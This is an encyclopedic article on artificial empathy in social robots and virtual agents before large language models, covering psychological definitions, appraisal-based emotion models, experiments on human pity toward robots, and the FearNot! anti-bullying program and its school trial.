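# Artificial empathy in social robots and virtual agents before large language models

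## What empathy means for a machine, and who tried to build it

Artificial empathy is the attempt to give machines some counterpart of the human capacity to understand and respond to what others feel. From the late 1990s to about 2020, researchers pursued it mainly in social robots, which interact with people through signals such as gaze, gesture and tone of voice, and in virtual agents, animated characters that do much the same on a screen. These machines worked as tutors, game partners and health counsellors, and some played victims to make people feel sorry for them. The theory behind them came mostly from psychology, which had no agreed definition of empathy.

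The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the English word "empathy" in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Before that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, people mostly said "sympathy". Researchers later used the word for several different reactions, and a machine can have a version of one without the others.

### The parts of empathy

Suppose Nora comes home and finds her flatmate Tom slumped at the kitchen table over a letter turning him down for a job he badly wanted.

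Nora's mood may sink as she walks in, before she has seen the letter or noticed that Tom is the reason. This is *emotional contagion*, catching another's emotional state without understanding its cause. It also happens among newborns, when one baby's crying sets off the others. In the strict sense, *affective empathy* requires Nora both to feel sad and to know, at least dimly, that her sadness is about Tom and not about her own day. Many authors use the term more loosely, for any case of sharing another's feelings or responding emotionally to them.

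*Cognitive empathy* is working out what Tom feels and why. Nora can do that without feeling anything herself, and so can the rival who got the job. *Empathic concern*, which many authors call sympathy, is caring about Tom's welfare in a way that disposes Nora to help. She can feel it without sharing his disappointment. Psychologists also distinguish *personal distress*, in which seeing Tom makes Nora feel bad, so she leaves.

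On a real evening these reactions would mix, but they affect what Nora does in different ways. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson defends the hypothesis that empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. He reports quite strong support from 35 years of laboratory experiments. Affective empathy leads to helping less reliably. Nurses and others who face misery daily can suffer compassion fatigue, and an observer overwhelmed by the shared feeling may have no attention left for the sufferer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that concern can arise without any shared feeling, from a fairly detached recognition that somebody is in need. So a machine that detects sadness, or even mirrors it, won't necessarily help anyone.

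### Two definitions and a layered model

Most engineers who wanted a definition took it from Martin Hoffman or Frans de Waal. Hoffman, a developmental psychologist, started from the innocent bystander who sees someone in pain or danger, which *Empathy, Its Arousal, and Prosocial Functioning* (Hoffman, 2000) treats as the prototype of a moral encounter. He defined empathy as involving psychological processes that give a person "feelings that are more congruent with another's situation than with his own situation". If Nora knows that a letter Tom hasn't opened contains bad news, her sadness for him counts as empathy even while he is cheerful. Stricter theorists would exclude this case because they require the two people to be in very similar states. Hoffman's definition suits a machine because a program can often identify a situation, such as a lost game or a failed test, more reliably than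 it can recognize a facial expression.

De Waal, a primatologist, wanted a definition that would cover other animals as well. De Waal (2008), in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism*, defines empathy as the capacity to do three things:

- be affected by and share the emotional state of another;
- assess the reasons for that state;
- identify with the other and adopt the other's perspective.

De Waal uses the word "empathy" even when only the first capacity is present, as in a mouse that reacts more strongly to pain when it sees another mouse in pain. *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots* (Paiva, Leite and colleagues, 2017), the field's main survey, adopts his definition and then explains it using Hoffman's, as if the two were the same. But de Waal's first capacity is sharing another's emotional state, whereas Hoffman requires only a feeling that fits the other's situation, which is a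 considerable difference for a machine whose feelings are in doubt.

De Waal's account rests on the perception-action model, which he and Stephanie Preston put forward in 2002. In this model, attending to another's state automatically and unconsciously activates the observer's own neural representations of similar states, which then prime matching bodily responses. The effect is stronger between individuals who are alike or close. Brain imaging gives the model some support, since part of the insula is active both when people feel disgust and when they watch someone else express it. De Waal pictures empathy as a Russian doll. The innermost doll is this matching mechanism, which produces emotional contagion. The next is concern for the other, as when a chimpanzee puts an arm around the loser of a fight. The outermost is perspective-taking, which allows help that fits the other's particular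 need. The outer layers depend on a growing distinction between self and other, but they stay connected to the core. De Waal argues that perspective-taking without this emotional core would be a cold skill, as useful to a torturer as to a helper.

The core of the doll, matching another's state, also has limits on its own. In experiments from the 1960s, monkeys refused to pull a chain that brought them food if it also gave a companion an electric shock. De Waal concedes that they may only have been avoiding their own unpleasant arousal. A later summary of the research, reproduced by MindBlog (2017), holds that all forms of empathy draw on shared representations, even when the observer does not experience the shared state or gets it wrong. That leaves some room for a machine analogue of empathy, without any claim that the machine feels. Minoru Asada later used the doll as a plan for building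 robots, but most engineers started near the outer layers, with rules linking situations to emotions.

### Emotion as something a program can compute

Those rules came largely from appraisal theory. An appraisal is a person's judgement of an event against their goals and standards, and the pattern of judgements determines the emotion. De Melo, Paiva and Gratch, writing about games, express these judgements as questions: does this event serve my goals, who is responsible for it, and can I cope with it? Tom's letter blocks a goal. If he blames himself, he may feel shame, and if he thinks the employer cheated, he will be angry. If he has two other interviews next week, the same letter may only annoy him. Marsella, Gratch and Petta, in *Computational Models of Emotion*, describe a loop in which an appraisal produces an emotion, the emotion prompts an action or a change of mind, and the person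 then appraises the changed situation. They trace the large majority of computational models of emotion to this tradition.

The version that programmers used most was the OCC model, named after Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, who published it in 1988. It sorts emotions by whether a person is reacting to an event, to someone's responsibility for an event, or to an object. *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (2022), the second edition of their book, keeps this starting point. One family of emotions concerns the fortunes of others. Nora likes Tom and is displeased because she judges the letter undesirable for him, so the model labels her emotion as feeling sorry for him. If she disliked him and the news pleased her, the label would be gloating. In the model, the strength of the reaction also depends on how bad the event is for Tom and whether he deserved it. A programmer could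 turn much of this rule-by-rule detail into if-then statements. In *There and Back Again* (2022), a chapter of the second edition, Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella credit that detail with invigorating research on emotion in computing.

Other systems represented emotion as a point in a space. PAD space, from work by Albert Mehrabian and James Russell in 1974, has three scales: pleasure, arousal (how activated a person is) and dominance (how much in control they are). Tom at the table is low on all three. If the letter made him furious instead, his arousal and dominance would rise while his pleasure stayed low. In a typical program, events move the point, and it drifts back to a resting place when nothing happens. Marsella and colleagues explain that PAD appeals to animators because three continuous numbers translate easily into continuous features of movement, such as how wide a gesture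 is.

The drawback of a PAD point is that it doesn't record what an emotion is about. It can represent Tom as miserable, but not as miserable about the letter. A program that only moves its own PAD point toward Tom's therefore has something like emotional contagion. It needs appraisal rules, or something equivalent, to have a counterpart of cognitive empathy. Several designers used appraisal to decide which way to move the PAD point.

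### The research communities

Affective computing took its name from a 1997 book by Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *What Lies Beneath*, a survey of 67 computational models of emotion, describes the field as the study of systems that can recognise, express and "have" emotions, with the last verb in quotation marks. Researchers wanted such systems for several reasons. Psychologists wanted working models because building them would force vague theories to become precise, and they judged a model by how closely it matched people. Some AI researchers followed Herbert Simon, who had argued in 1967 that emotions interrupt thought when a neglected goal needs attention, and they hoped to build agents that managed multiple goals better. Interface designers asked whether emotion made a computer more effective or more pleasant to use, which didn't require the computer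 to have an inner emotion. For example, the tutoring character Cosmo applauded a student because its teaching goals called for congratulation, and its designers didn't need to model how Cosmo felt.

Builders of virtual agents made empathy a goal in its own right. Aylett (2016), in *Am I bovvered?*, dates the idea of an "empathic agent" to VICTEC, a project the European Union funded from 2001. Its members wanted characters that could show empathy for one another, or fail to, and characters whose appearance and plight would trigger empathy in the user. They hoped to change attitudes and behaviour, and reasoned that people would have to care about a character before its story could affect them.

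The standard early example in social robotics is Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s. Kismet had large eyes and movable eyebrows, ears and lips, and it babbled instead of talking. Its software used mainly pitch and energy to sort a speaker's tone into categories such as praise, prohibition, comfort and a bid for attention. The category shifted the robot's internal state along three axes, similar to those of PAD space: arousal, valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and stance (open or withdrawn). That state then set its face, posture and voice, so a scolding made it look downcast. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, call it the canonical emotion-aware robot and stress that it responded appropriately without any language. Breazeal wanted people to engage with the robot somewhat as they would with an infant. It is doubtful that Kismet had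 empathy in any of the senses above, because it reacted to how people treated it, which is closer to contagion than to understanding, and it had no model of what might be wrong in the speaker's life.

Developmental roboticists thought that programming empathic responses directly was the wrong approach. They wanted empathy to develop from simpler processes, such as imitation and bodily states, through interaction with a caregiver, and they hoped to learn something about human infants too. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines could make morally acceptable choices, cared more about conduct than about expressive faces. Even a faceless robot would meet their goal if it predicted that a person was about to get hurt and stepped in.

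### Agents that elicit empathy and agents that express it

Ana Paiva's 2011 definition of an empathic agent, which she and her colleagues also use in their survey, includes both of VICTEC's goals. An agent is empathic if it responds emotionally in a way that fits the situation of the user or another agent more than its own, or if its design and behaviour lead users to respond in a way that fits the agent's situation. Both parts echo Hoffman's definition of empathy. In the kitchen example, the first kind of agent takes Nora's place and the second takes Tom's.

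An agent in Tom's place is an *empathy-eliciting agent*. It needs a predicament that people can understand, a readable expression, and enough similarity to users that they can identify with it, but it doesn't need empathy of its own. An agent in Nora's place is an *empathy-expressing agent*, and Paiva and colleagues divide its work into three processes. First, a mechanism produces an empathic emotion from the other's expression or situation. Modulation then strengthens or weakens that emotion according to mood, liking, familiarity and similar factors. Finally, a response shows the emotion or acts on it. In their survey, they found that modulation had received little attention.

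Under this definition, a program can "respond emotionally" by computing a value called sadness and lowering the corners of a mouth. Experimenters could not check whether an agent felt anything, so they usually measured *perceived empathy*, which is how empathic users judge the agent to be, along with effects such as trust or enjoyment. High scores on these questionnaires are good evidence of how users respond to the agent, but they provide very little evidence of what it would do if helping someone interfered with its task.

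### Why faces, gestures, menus and scripts

Today the obvious way to make a machine seem empathic is to have it talk. Lim and Yalçin explain that open conversation remained an unsolved problem for decades before large language models, so designers concentrated on expressive behaviour and kept the language minimal. Designers usually built one component to perceive the user, another to produce expressions, and a controller between them that followed rules from psychological theory.

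Programs that recognised emotion from faces, voices or bodily signals also had trouble with real people, who differ in how much they show and sometimes hide what they feel. The problem nearly disappeared in virtual worlds, where the software could look up what had happened to another character. For real users, designers reduced the problem by restricting the interaction. When users picked their replies from a menu, the program did not have to interpret their words, and a writer could prepare suitable answers in advance. In a game, the program could infer much about how the player was likely to feel from the score.

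Paiva and colleagues observe that most psychological models lack the parameters and exact rules a program requires, so engineers had to invent them, and the more they invented, the harder it was to defend the claim that a system was based on a theory. Some researchers instead trained models on recordings of people in empathic situations, but this took many hours of data, and the results transferred poorly to new settings. Many others ran Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls an agent that participants believe is autonomous. These studies can show how people react to an empathic machine before anyone can build one, but they provide no evidence that a program could choose the same responses on its own.

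Nilay Yalçin and Steve DiPaola developed M-Path, a conversational character. In a 2019 test, people perceived low-level, affective empathy from its facial expressions alone, and adding empathic language did not significantly increase that perception.

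## Characters and robots designed to make people feel empathy

With an empathy-eliciting agent, the person watching does the empathising, so the designer only has to give that person something to respond to.

Paiva and colleagues describe two ways to evoke empathy, which roughly match the inner and outer layers of de Waal's doll. A visible sign of emotion, such as a cry or a drooping head, can trigger an involuntary reaction in the viewer. A story can lead the viewer to take the character's perspective. Carmen's Bright IDEAS, a University of Southern California program for mothers of children with cancer, used both. Its main character, Carmen, also had a sick child and talked through her problems with a counsellor called Gina, while the user influenced Carmen's thoughts and so the course of the story. FearNot!, in which schoolchildren advised a bullied character, worked on the same principle.

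Programs like these combine so many elements that their effects can't be traced to any one of them. Other researchers tried to vary the elements separately, with mixed success.

### Visible suffering

Pleo is a small robot dinosaur from the company Ugobe. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) showed people videos of somebody treating Pleo kindly or choking, beating and dropping it. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reports that there were forty viewers, and that Pleo cried and choked under abuse and purred and babbled under affection. The viewers' skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so tracks bodily arousal, was higher during the abuse videos. Afterwards they also reported more negative feelings, fewer positive ones, and concern for the robot. In a later repetition, 62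 viewers reported the same pattern of feelings, and their facial expressions also differed between the two kinds of video.

Some of the original viewers had spent ten minutes with Pleo, a toy dinosaur, beforehand. Familiarity usually strengthens empathy between people, but it made no difference here, perhaps because ten minutes was too short.

Skin conductance measures arousal but can't distinguish pity from disgust or dislike of choking noises. The questionnaires help, although people who have just watched a torture video can probably guess the expected response to "I felt pity for the robot." More recent work by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University better isolates the effect of a robot's distress signals. heise online's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?* reports that her team had some participants shake a robot that either showed signs of pain, including pitiful noises, or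 did not. People felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that seemed to be in pain.

### Looking human

Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2008), in *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*, found that people empathise more with robots that look more human. They found the same in a 2009 web experiment with 120 participants. Participants watched clips of about thirty seconds with five protagonists, ranging from a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner to a human child in the film *The 400 Blows*. Other people in the clips either treated the protagonist neutrally or mistreated it, for example by mocking or hitting it. Participants felt sorrier for the child and the more humanoid robots than for the Roomba and another robot without a human shape. Their scores on a questionnaire about their general tendency to empathise did not predict how sorry they felt.

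The protagonists appeared in different scenes. Different things happened to the humanoid robot and the Roomba, and the child's scenes came from a feature film, where they were presumably meant to be moving. The ranking may therefore reflect what happened to the protagonists as much as how they looked.

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, avoided this problem by showing identical abuse of a human and of a robot. Across 16 clips, they found no significant difference in how morally acceptable people considered the abuse. But this is a judgement about the abuser, and people can disapprove of kicking a robot without feeling sorry for it. Kuster and colleagues came closer to Riek's question in *I saw it on YouTube*, which showed 160 people popular videos of Boston Dynamics robots and a Roomba. Their results suggest that human-like abilities make people more inclined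 to see a mind in a robot, while its appearance may do more to attract compassion. This gives Riek's conclusion some support, but the videos again differed in much besides the robot.

### A person behind the robot

In an experiment by Kwak and colleagues (2013), reported in *What makes people empathize with an emotional robot?*, children empathised more with a robot when it conveyed the emotions of a person somewhere else than when it expressed emotions of its own. The robot, called Mung, could light up with coloured "bruises". Each child taught it and then tested it, and could give it electric shocks for wrong answers, an arrangement borrowed from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Paiva and colleagues give the sample as thirty children.

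Paiva and colleagues take this as a sign that people may feel less empathy for a robot the more autonomous it seems. A simpler explanation is that children in the proxy condition could feel sorry for a human being. If so, the experiment compared empathy for a person represented by a robot with empathy for a robot itself, and provides little evidence about how the degree of autonomy affects empathy.

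An experiment by Hayes and colleagues, described in the same survey, fits the simpler explanation. A robot called Keepon competed against a person in a counting game. It made neutral remarks in one condition, urged the person to let it catch up for its own benefit in another, and pleaded to win for its programmer's benefit in a third. People helped more in response to either appeal than to the neutral remarks, and they helped most when the robot appealed on its programmer's behalf.

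### A body in the room

*A Simulated Robot versus a Real Robot* (Seo, 2015), from the University of Manitoba, examines whether people pity a robot on a screen as much as a physical one. Simulated robots are much cheaper to work with, so the answer matters to anyone who uses them in place of real ones.

A participant takes turns solving a Sudoku with NAO, a humanoid robot 57 centimetres tall, which makes small talk about the weather and weekend plans. After five minutes NAO's movements become jittery, its voice becomes distorted, and it starts proposing impossible answers, such as 12. Later it says that it has a computer virus, that the only cure is to erase its memory, and that it doesn't want to forget anything. If the participant offers to fetch the researcher, NAO asks them not to. A few minutes later the researcher comes in anyway, looking bored, and presses a button on the robot's head.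 After about ten seconds NAO introduces itself in a different voice and asks for the participant's name.

By then the participant has a questionnaire listing 24 adjectives and rates how strongly they feel each one from 1 to 5, for a total between 24 and 120. Seo first checked that the story evoked empathy. Twelve people who went through it averaged 66, against 55 for twelve who played Sudoku with a healthy robot. Seo then tested three versions of the full story with 39 people. Scores were 66 with the physical robot, 55 with an animated NAO on a screen, and 56 with a "mixed-reality" NAO, which a screen showed standing on the real table.

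The difference was statistically significant, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The physical-robot group has the same size, mean and spread as the group in the earlier check, so these are apparently the same twelve people. If they happened to be unusually soft-hearted, both results are inflated.
- The simulated robots took up less of the participants' field of view, and they lacked the noise of gears. Seo mentions both problems but doubts that they explain the result.
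- The adjectives include "alarmed", "perturbed" and "uneasy" as well as "compassionate" and "tender". The total therefore mixes empathic concern with personal distress, and a real machine jerking about across the table could raise it without making anyone more compassionate.

The on-screen score was also about the same as the score for Sudoku with a healthy robot. The simulated robot's misfortune may have evoked no measurable empathy, which Seo considers a question for a separate study.

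In a second experiment, Kwak and colleagues also found more empathy for a physically embodied robot than for a disembodied one. In an experiment with 32 people, described in *Are physically embodied social agents better than disembodied social agents?*, Lee, Jung and colleagues found that a physical body strengthened the feeling of being with a social partner. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

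### Being on the same side

*Bystander Responses to a Violent Incident in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (Slater, Rovira and colleagues, 2013) examined what people did for a character as well as what they said they felt. The researchers recruited 40 male supporters of the English football club Arsenal and placed each in a life-size virtual bar, where a man came over and talked about football for a few minutes. For half of the participants, he wore a red Arsenal shirt and spoke enthusiastically about the club, while for the other half he wore a plain red shirt and had no strong feelings about Arsenal. Then a second man walked over, picked a fight with him, and finally pushed him against a wall.

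The researchers counted how often each participant intervened. (Paiva and colleagues' survey mistakenly says that they measured speed.) When the victim supported Arsenal, participants made an average of 6.5 physical interventions, such as moving towards the two men, against 2.3 when he didn't. They also spoke up more often, 5.8 times against 2.9, but that difference was not statistically significant. Half of the victims occasionally looked towards the participant, which had no effect. But among participants who met the Arsenal fan, the more they *believed* that he was looking to them for help, the more they intervened.

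The interviews afterwards suggest that empathy may not be why participants helped the victim more when he supported Arsenal, as they did. About one in six statements from participants who had met the neutral victim expressed concern or pity for him, but none from those who had met the Arsenal supporter did. The latter group talked more about anger and frustration, and 40 per cent of what they had said during the fight was confrontational, compared with 17 per cent in the other group. The attacker had gone after the victim for supporting Arsenal, which insulted the participants too, so they may have been defending their club. The shirt, the friendly conversation and the insult also changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them made people intervene. It is good evidence that people will act on behalf of an animated character, though poor evidence that they do so out of empathy.

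Designers can also create similarity during an interaction. Gonsior and colleagues had a robotic head called EDDIE play a guessing game with people, and in one condition it expressed emotions and adapted them to the user's. Those users were more likely to help EDDIE afterwards with a dull-sounding task, classifying objects in a picture. The control version showed no emotion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of adapting to the user from the effect of expressing any emotion.

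### A life outside the consulting room

A back story gives people a reason for the distress they see. In *Building Virtual Humans with Back Stories*, Cordar, Borish and colleagues (2014) tested one on 35 first-year medical students, who were practising how to interview a patient with depression. The medical students typed questions to a virtual patient named Cynthia Young, a 21-year-old student. For 18 of them, the program also played four short scenes from her life, made with the video game *The Sims 3* and lasting about 90 seconds in total. Cynthia struggles to get out of bed, eats ice cream, falls asleep in front of the television, and cries at the kitchen table.

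Next, every student interviewed an actor playing a depressed soldier whose sister had died. The actor didn't know which students had seen the scenes, and filled in a 14-item checklist about each one. The two groups differed significantly on two items. The actor reported that 94 per cent of the students who had seen the scenes made supportive or empathetic statements, compared with 59 per cent of the others. The actor also found 67 per cent of those who had seen the scenes warm and caring, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

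Cordar and colleagues also had raters score the transcripts for empathy, and the two groups scored almost the same, 2.26 and 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 6. They point out that a transcript leaves out tone of voice and eye contact. That could explain why some students seemed warmer, but it is a less convincing explanation for the item on supportive statements, which ought to show up in a transcript. With 14 items, one or two may also differ by chance. The transcripts also showed no difference in how the students had treated Cynthia herself, so the study doesn't establish that the back story made anyone feel more for her. Because the scenes showed her crying as well as telling her story, any benefit could have come from either.

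### Staged distress

Seo's participants felt sorry for a NAO robot over a fictional virus. The reset button on its head was also fictional. A hidden operator controlled the conversation, mostly with prepared lines. Repeated syllables in the text made the robot stutter, markers for pitch and speed distorted its voice, and the software quickly replayed part of a gesture to make it tremble. Seo had first tried to create the tremble by sending the joints to random angles, but gave that up because it might have broken the robot.

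Making NAO's performance believable took more work than the team had expected. In Robohub's *Would you feel sorry for a simulated robot?*, they call it the really hard part of the project and explain that they brought in a local artist company. The work went into the script and the acting, and didn't give NAO anything like fear. Participants' scores would have been the same if NAO had felt something like fear, provided that it behaved the same way.

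The other experiments also varied what people saw or believed and measured how they reacted, so their results are about human psychology. Strong pity for Pleo is not evidence that Pleo suffers, or that it would do anything about someone else's suffering, as an empathy-expressing agent would need to. A designer can therefore deliberately make people pity a robot that has no feelings, and some critics object to this on moral grounds.

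The experiments provide narrower evidence about people than their number suggests, and newer research has not broadened it much. *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that used virtual or augmented reality to investigate social robots. Participants didn't interact with the robot in 15 of the studies, and only seven studies took physiological measurements. The samples were often small, and mostly young, Western and male.

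## FearNot!: virtual bullying victims in the classroom

Most experiments on pity for robots and virtual characters ended when the participant left the laboratory. The developers of FearNot! hoped that children who felt for a virtual victim of bullying, and tried to help, would cope better with bullying at their own school.

FearNot! stands for "Fun with Empathic Agents to achieve Novel Outcomes in Teaching". The VICTEC project developed the program for children aged 8 to 12, according to *Making child's play of emotional development* on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal. A later EU project, eCIRCUS, tested version 2.0 in British and German schools.

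Schools already used role-play to teach social skills. But Vannini, Enz and colleagues (2011) point out in *FearNot!* that role-play takes a lot of staff time, and that victims may find it hard to talk about their fears in front of the whole class, especially if the bully is there. With FearNot!, each child sits alone at a computer and acts as an "invisible friend" to a virtual victim.

### An episode and a conversation

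The program alternates between cartoon episodes, which the child watches, and conversations with the victim. Dias and Paiva (2005), in *Feeling and Reasoning*, describe the first episode. John is studying in a classroom when Luke, who dislikes him, comes in and insults him. John considers fighting back but is too frightened, so he does nothing. Luke notices John's books on the table, pushes them to the floor and taunts him. When John picks them up, Luke shoves him from behind. John falls over and cries, and Luke calls him a wimp and warns him not to tell anyone. (Girls start with a separate set of episodes, with less hitting and more exclusion and rumour-spreading.)

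The designers gave each character goals and emotional tendencies. The software uses these to determine each character's next action instead of following a move-by-move script, so the child's advice can change the following episode.

After the episode, the child types advice to John into a box that resembles an instant messenger. The 2005 version could recognise three suggestions: fight back, ignore the bully, or tell someone. It looked for keywords, so any message containing "hit", "kick" or "punch" counted as advice to fight. The program then checked what John had already tried. If he had never fought back, he accepted the suggestion to fight and confronted Luke the next time Luke insulted him.

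In the version that schools later tested, the victim could also refuse the child's advice. Watson, Vannini and colleagues (2010) explain that the designers wanted this because real friends don't always take advice either (*Inter-cultural differences in response to a computer-based anti-bullying intervention*). A victim who doesn't feel strong enough to stand up to the bully won't do it, whatever the child has typed.

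Advice that the victim follows can still fail. The researchers gave every coping strategy a success rating from 0 (never works) to 10 (always works), based on earlier studies of bullied children and varying with the type of bullying. The questionnaire that Watson and colleagues used to test children's knowledge of coping gives an idea of the team's views, though its ratings may not match those in the software. In the questionnaire, telling a friend or a teacher scores 8, telling parents 7, fighting the bully 5, ignoring the bully 4 and staying away from school 0. A strategy's success in FearNot! therefore reflects the researchers' estimate of what works, which may be wrong for a child's own school.

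### How John decides

The characters run on FAtiMA (FearNot! Affective Mind Architecture), which turns the OCC model's emotion categories into quantities that influence what a character does.

When something happens, FAtiMA appraises it and gives each resulting emotion a potential strength. A character has a threshold for each of the OCC model's 22 emotion types, and the program subtracts the threshold from the potential. Suppose that an insult has an anger potential of 6. A hot-tempered character with a threshold of 2 gets angry with an intensity of 4, while a placid one with a threshold of 5 barely reacts. The emotion then fades according to the formula

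intensity after time *t* = initial intensity × e^(−*bt*)

where *b* sets how quickly that character gets over that kind of emotion. If *b* is 0.1 per second, an anger of 4 falls to about 1.5 after ten seconds. The program also keeps a running mood, which positive emotions raise and negative ones lower, and a bad mood makes further negative emotions stronger.

Some reactions involve no planning. John cries when he is very sad, and Luke taunts when he gloats. For everything else, FAtiMA uses a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a goal. Each plan produces hope, which depends on how much the goal matters and how likely the plan is to succeed, and fear, which depends on how likely failure is and how bad it would be. A character with several goals works on the one that currently produces the strongest emotions.

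Being insulted triggers John's goal of fighting back, but every plan he can find carries some risk that Luke will hit him, which threatens his goal of not getting hurt. Since the designers made John fearful, his fear outweighs his hope and he gives up. FAtiMA then lowers the importance of the abandoned goal, which makes the failure less distressing. Dias and Paiva call this *mental disengagement*, one of several ways a character can cope by changing its interpretation of a situation instead of the situation itself.

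The child's advice changes the same quantities. Typing "hit him" increases the importance of fighting back, so the emotions attached to that goal outweigh John's fear of getting hurt. John can then accept the risk or use *wishful thinking*, in which the program lowers his estimate of the chance that Luke will hit him.

In this example, John's emotions change what he does as well as how he looks, but they concern his own welfare. The only clear reaction to someone else's fortunes is Luke's gloating, and the program relies on the child to feel sorry for John.

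FAtiMA remained in use after the anti-bullying project. Mascarenhas, Guimarães and colleagues (2021) describe in *FAtiMA Toolkit* how researchers added models of psychological drives, culture and empathy until the architecture became hard to use. They also had difficulty making full use of the original planner in some conversations. Their toolkit relies largely on rules that an author writes for each character. Developers have used it in two commercial games and to study how people respond to a robot teammate.

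### Whether children felt for the victim

Dias and Paiva tried the program on eleven children from a Portuguese school. The children liked John best and Luke least, felt sorry for John and were angry with Luke. An earlier version of FearNot!, with the same characters but with every action scripted, had produced much the same reactions, so the characters didn't need to be autonomous for children to feel sorry for John.

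The autonomous version may have made the conversations better. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), children who used it gave 1.9 for how real the conversations seemed, compared with 2.4 for the scripted version, and 1.27 for how much they had helped the victim, compared with 1.8. However, children typed messages to John in the autonomous version but chose their advice by pressing a button in the scripted one, and typing could by itself make a conversation seem more real. Eleven children are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

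Hall, Woods and colleagues (2006) studied a much larger group of 345 children and concluded that the children could recognise the characters' feelings and empathised with them. Neither study examined whether the children's own lives changed.

### The trial in 27 schools

Sapouna, Wolke and colleagues ran the most important test of that question in the 2007–08 school year and published it in 2010 as *Virtual Learning Intervention to Reduce Bullying Victimization in Primary School*. They approached 39 primary schools, of which 18 in the UK and 9 in Germany agreed to take part. The children were about nine years old on average, and the British children were roughly a year older than the German ones.

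The researchers had planned to assign classes at random, but many schools had computers that could not run the software properly. They therefore gave FearNot! to the classes with up-to-date computers. The other classes formed a control group, which followed its normal lessons and received the program after the study. All classes first heard a short talk about what bullying is. The FearNot! classes then used the program for 30 minutes a week over three weeks.

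Children filled in a questionnaire before the programme and again one week and four weeks after it. They counted as victims if they reported more than four incidents in the past month of either direct bullying, such as hitting, threats and name-calling, or relational bullying, such as exclusion and rumours. Sapouna and colleagues mainly wanted to know how many of the initial victims were no longer being victimised by the later questionnaires. Of the 1,129 children who entered the study, the analysis included the 942 who completed all three questionnaires.

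| Initial victims who had escaped | FearNot! classes | Control classes | Adjusted risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week after, both countries | 50.0% (53 of 106) | 35.5% (44 of 124) | 1.41 (1.02 to 1.81) |
| One week after, UK | 52.5% | 27.3% | 1.90 (1.23 to 2.57) |
| One week after, Germany | 46.8% | 48.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.37) |
| Four weeks after, both countries | 53.8% | 50.4% | 1.06 (0.76 to 1.36) |
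| Four weeks after, UK | 49.1% | 43.4% | 1.10 (0.66 to 1.56) |
| Four weeks after, Germany | 59.6% | 61.7% | 1.02 (0.63 to 1.33) |

Victims in the FearNot! classes were 41 per cent more likely to escape bullying than victims in the control classes (risk ratio 1.41). This estimate is adjusted for gender, age and the influence of classmates on one another. Its confidence interval only just excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect. The benefit appeared only in the UK, and it was no longer present in the data collected four weeks after the programme.

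The questionnaire covered the past month, so the first follow-up, one week after the children stopped using FearNot!, mostly measured the three weeks in which they were using it. The second follow-up covered the month after they had stopped, and the two groups hardly differed in that month.

Most of the effect comes from the low escape rate in the British control classes. At the first follow-up, around half of the victims had escaped victimization in the British FearNot! classes and in both groups of German classes, but only 27 per cent had in the British control classes. Three weeks later, the British control figure was 43 per cent. FearNot! may have helped British victims escape sooner than they otherwise would have, or the British control figure may have been low by chance at the first follow-up.

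Random allocation would have made it easier to choose between these explanations. Classes with better computers may differ in other ways. In 14 of the 20 FearNot! classes with complete information, fewer than a tenth of the pupils were entitled to welfare benefits such as free school meals, compared with 10 of the 20 control classes. The FearNot! classes were also smaller, averaging 23 pupils compared with 26. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few classes that is weak evidence that the groups were alike. The children also knew whether they had used the program, and the results are based on their own reports.

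The 26 per cent decrease in victimisation quoted in press reports of the trial was not statistically significant (adjusted risk ratio 0.74, interval 0.52 to 1.02). It was measured across all the children, including those who were not victims at the start. Among British children alone, victimisation fell by a significant 40 per cent at the first follow-up, but this effect had also disappeared by the second. The trial's 1,129 children included a control group, and only about 460 received the program.

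Sapouna and colleagues also checked whether watching the virtual bullying had led any pupils to become bullies. They found no sign of this at either follow-up.

### Why only in the UK?

The German children were younger and probably read and typed more slowly. They spent longer with the software than the British children, 58 minutes in total against 46, but got through about the same number of episodes and conversations. Both groups fell well short of the intended 90 minutes, and teachers in both countries complained that the software was unstable.

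German teachers followed the instructions more closely than British ones, so careless use of the program can't explain the difference. But they liked the program less. Of the ten German teachers, four rated it poor or very poor, and seven said they would probably or definitely not use it again. Of the 13 British teachers, one gave a poor rating and two would not use it again. Sapouna and colleagues suggest that the British teachers may have started more classroom discussions about FearNot!, in which case some of the benefit came from the discussions.

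### Coping skills and classmates who step in

Watson and colleagues tested 908 children from the trial to see whether FearNot! made children better at telling good strategies for handling bullies from bad ones. The children read short picture stories about bullying and ticked, from a list of 13 strategies, the ones they would recommend to the victim. Each child's score was the average rating of the strategies they had ticked, so ticking everything gave no advantage.

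FearNot! had no significant effect on these scores. British scores fell slightly during the study and German scores rose, but the same happened in the control classes. The paper's abstract partly credits FearNot! with the German improvement. The conclusion more accurately states that the extra improvement in the German FearNot! classes was not statistically significant.

This fits poorly with the trial's main result. In the FearNot! classes, British victims escaped bullying more often even though British children's knowledge of coping had not improved. German children's knowledge did improve, but the victims among them did not benefit. Knowing the right answer on a questionnaire may have little to do with using it when facing a bully.

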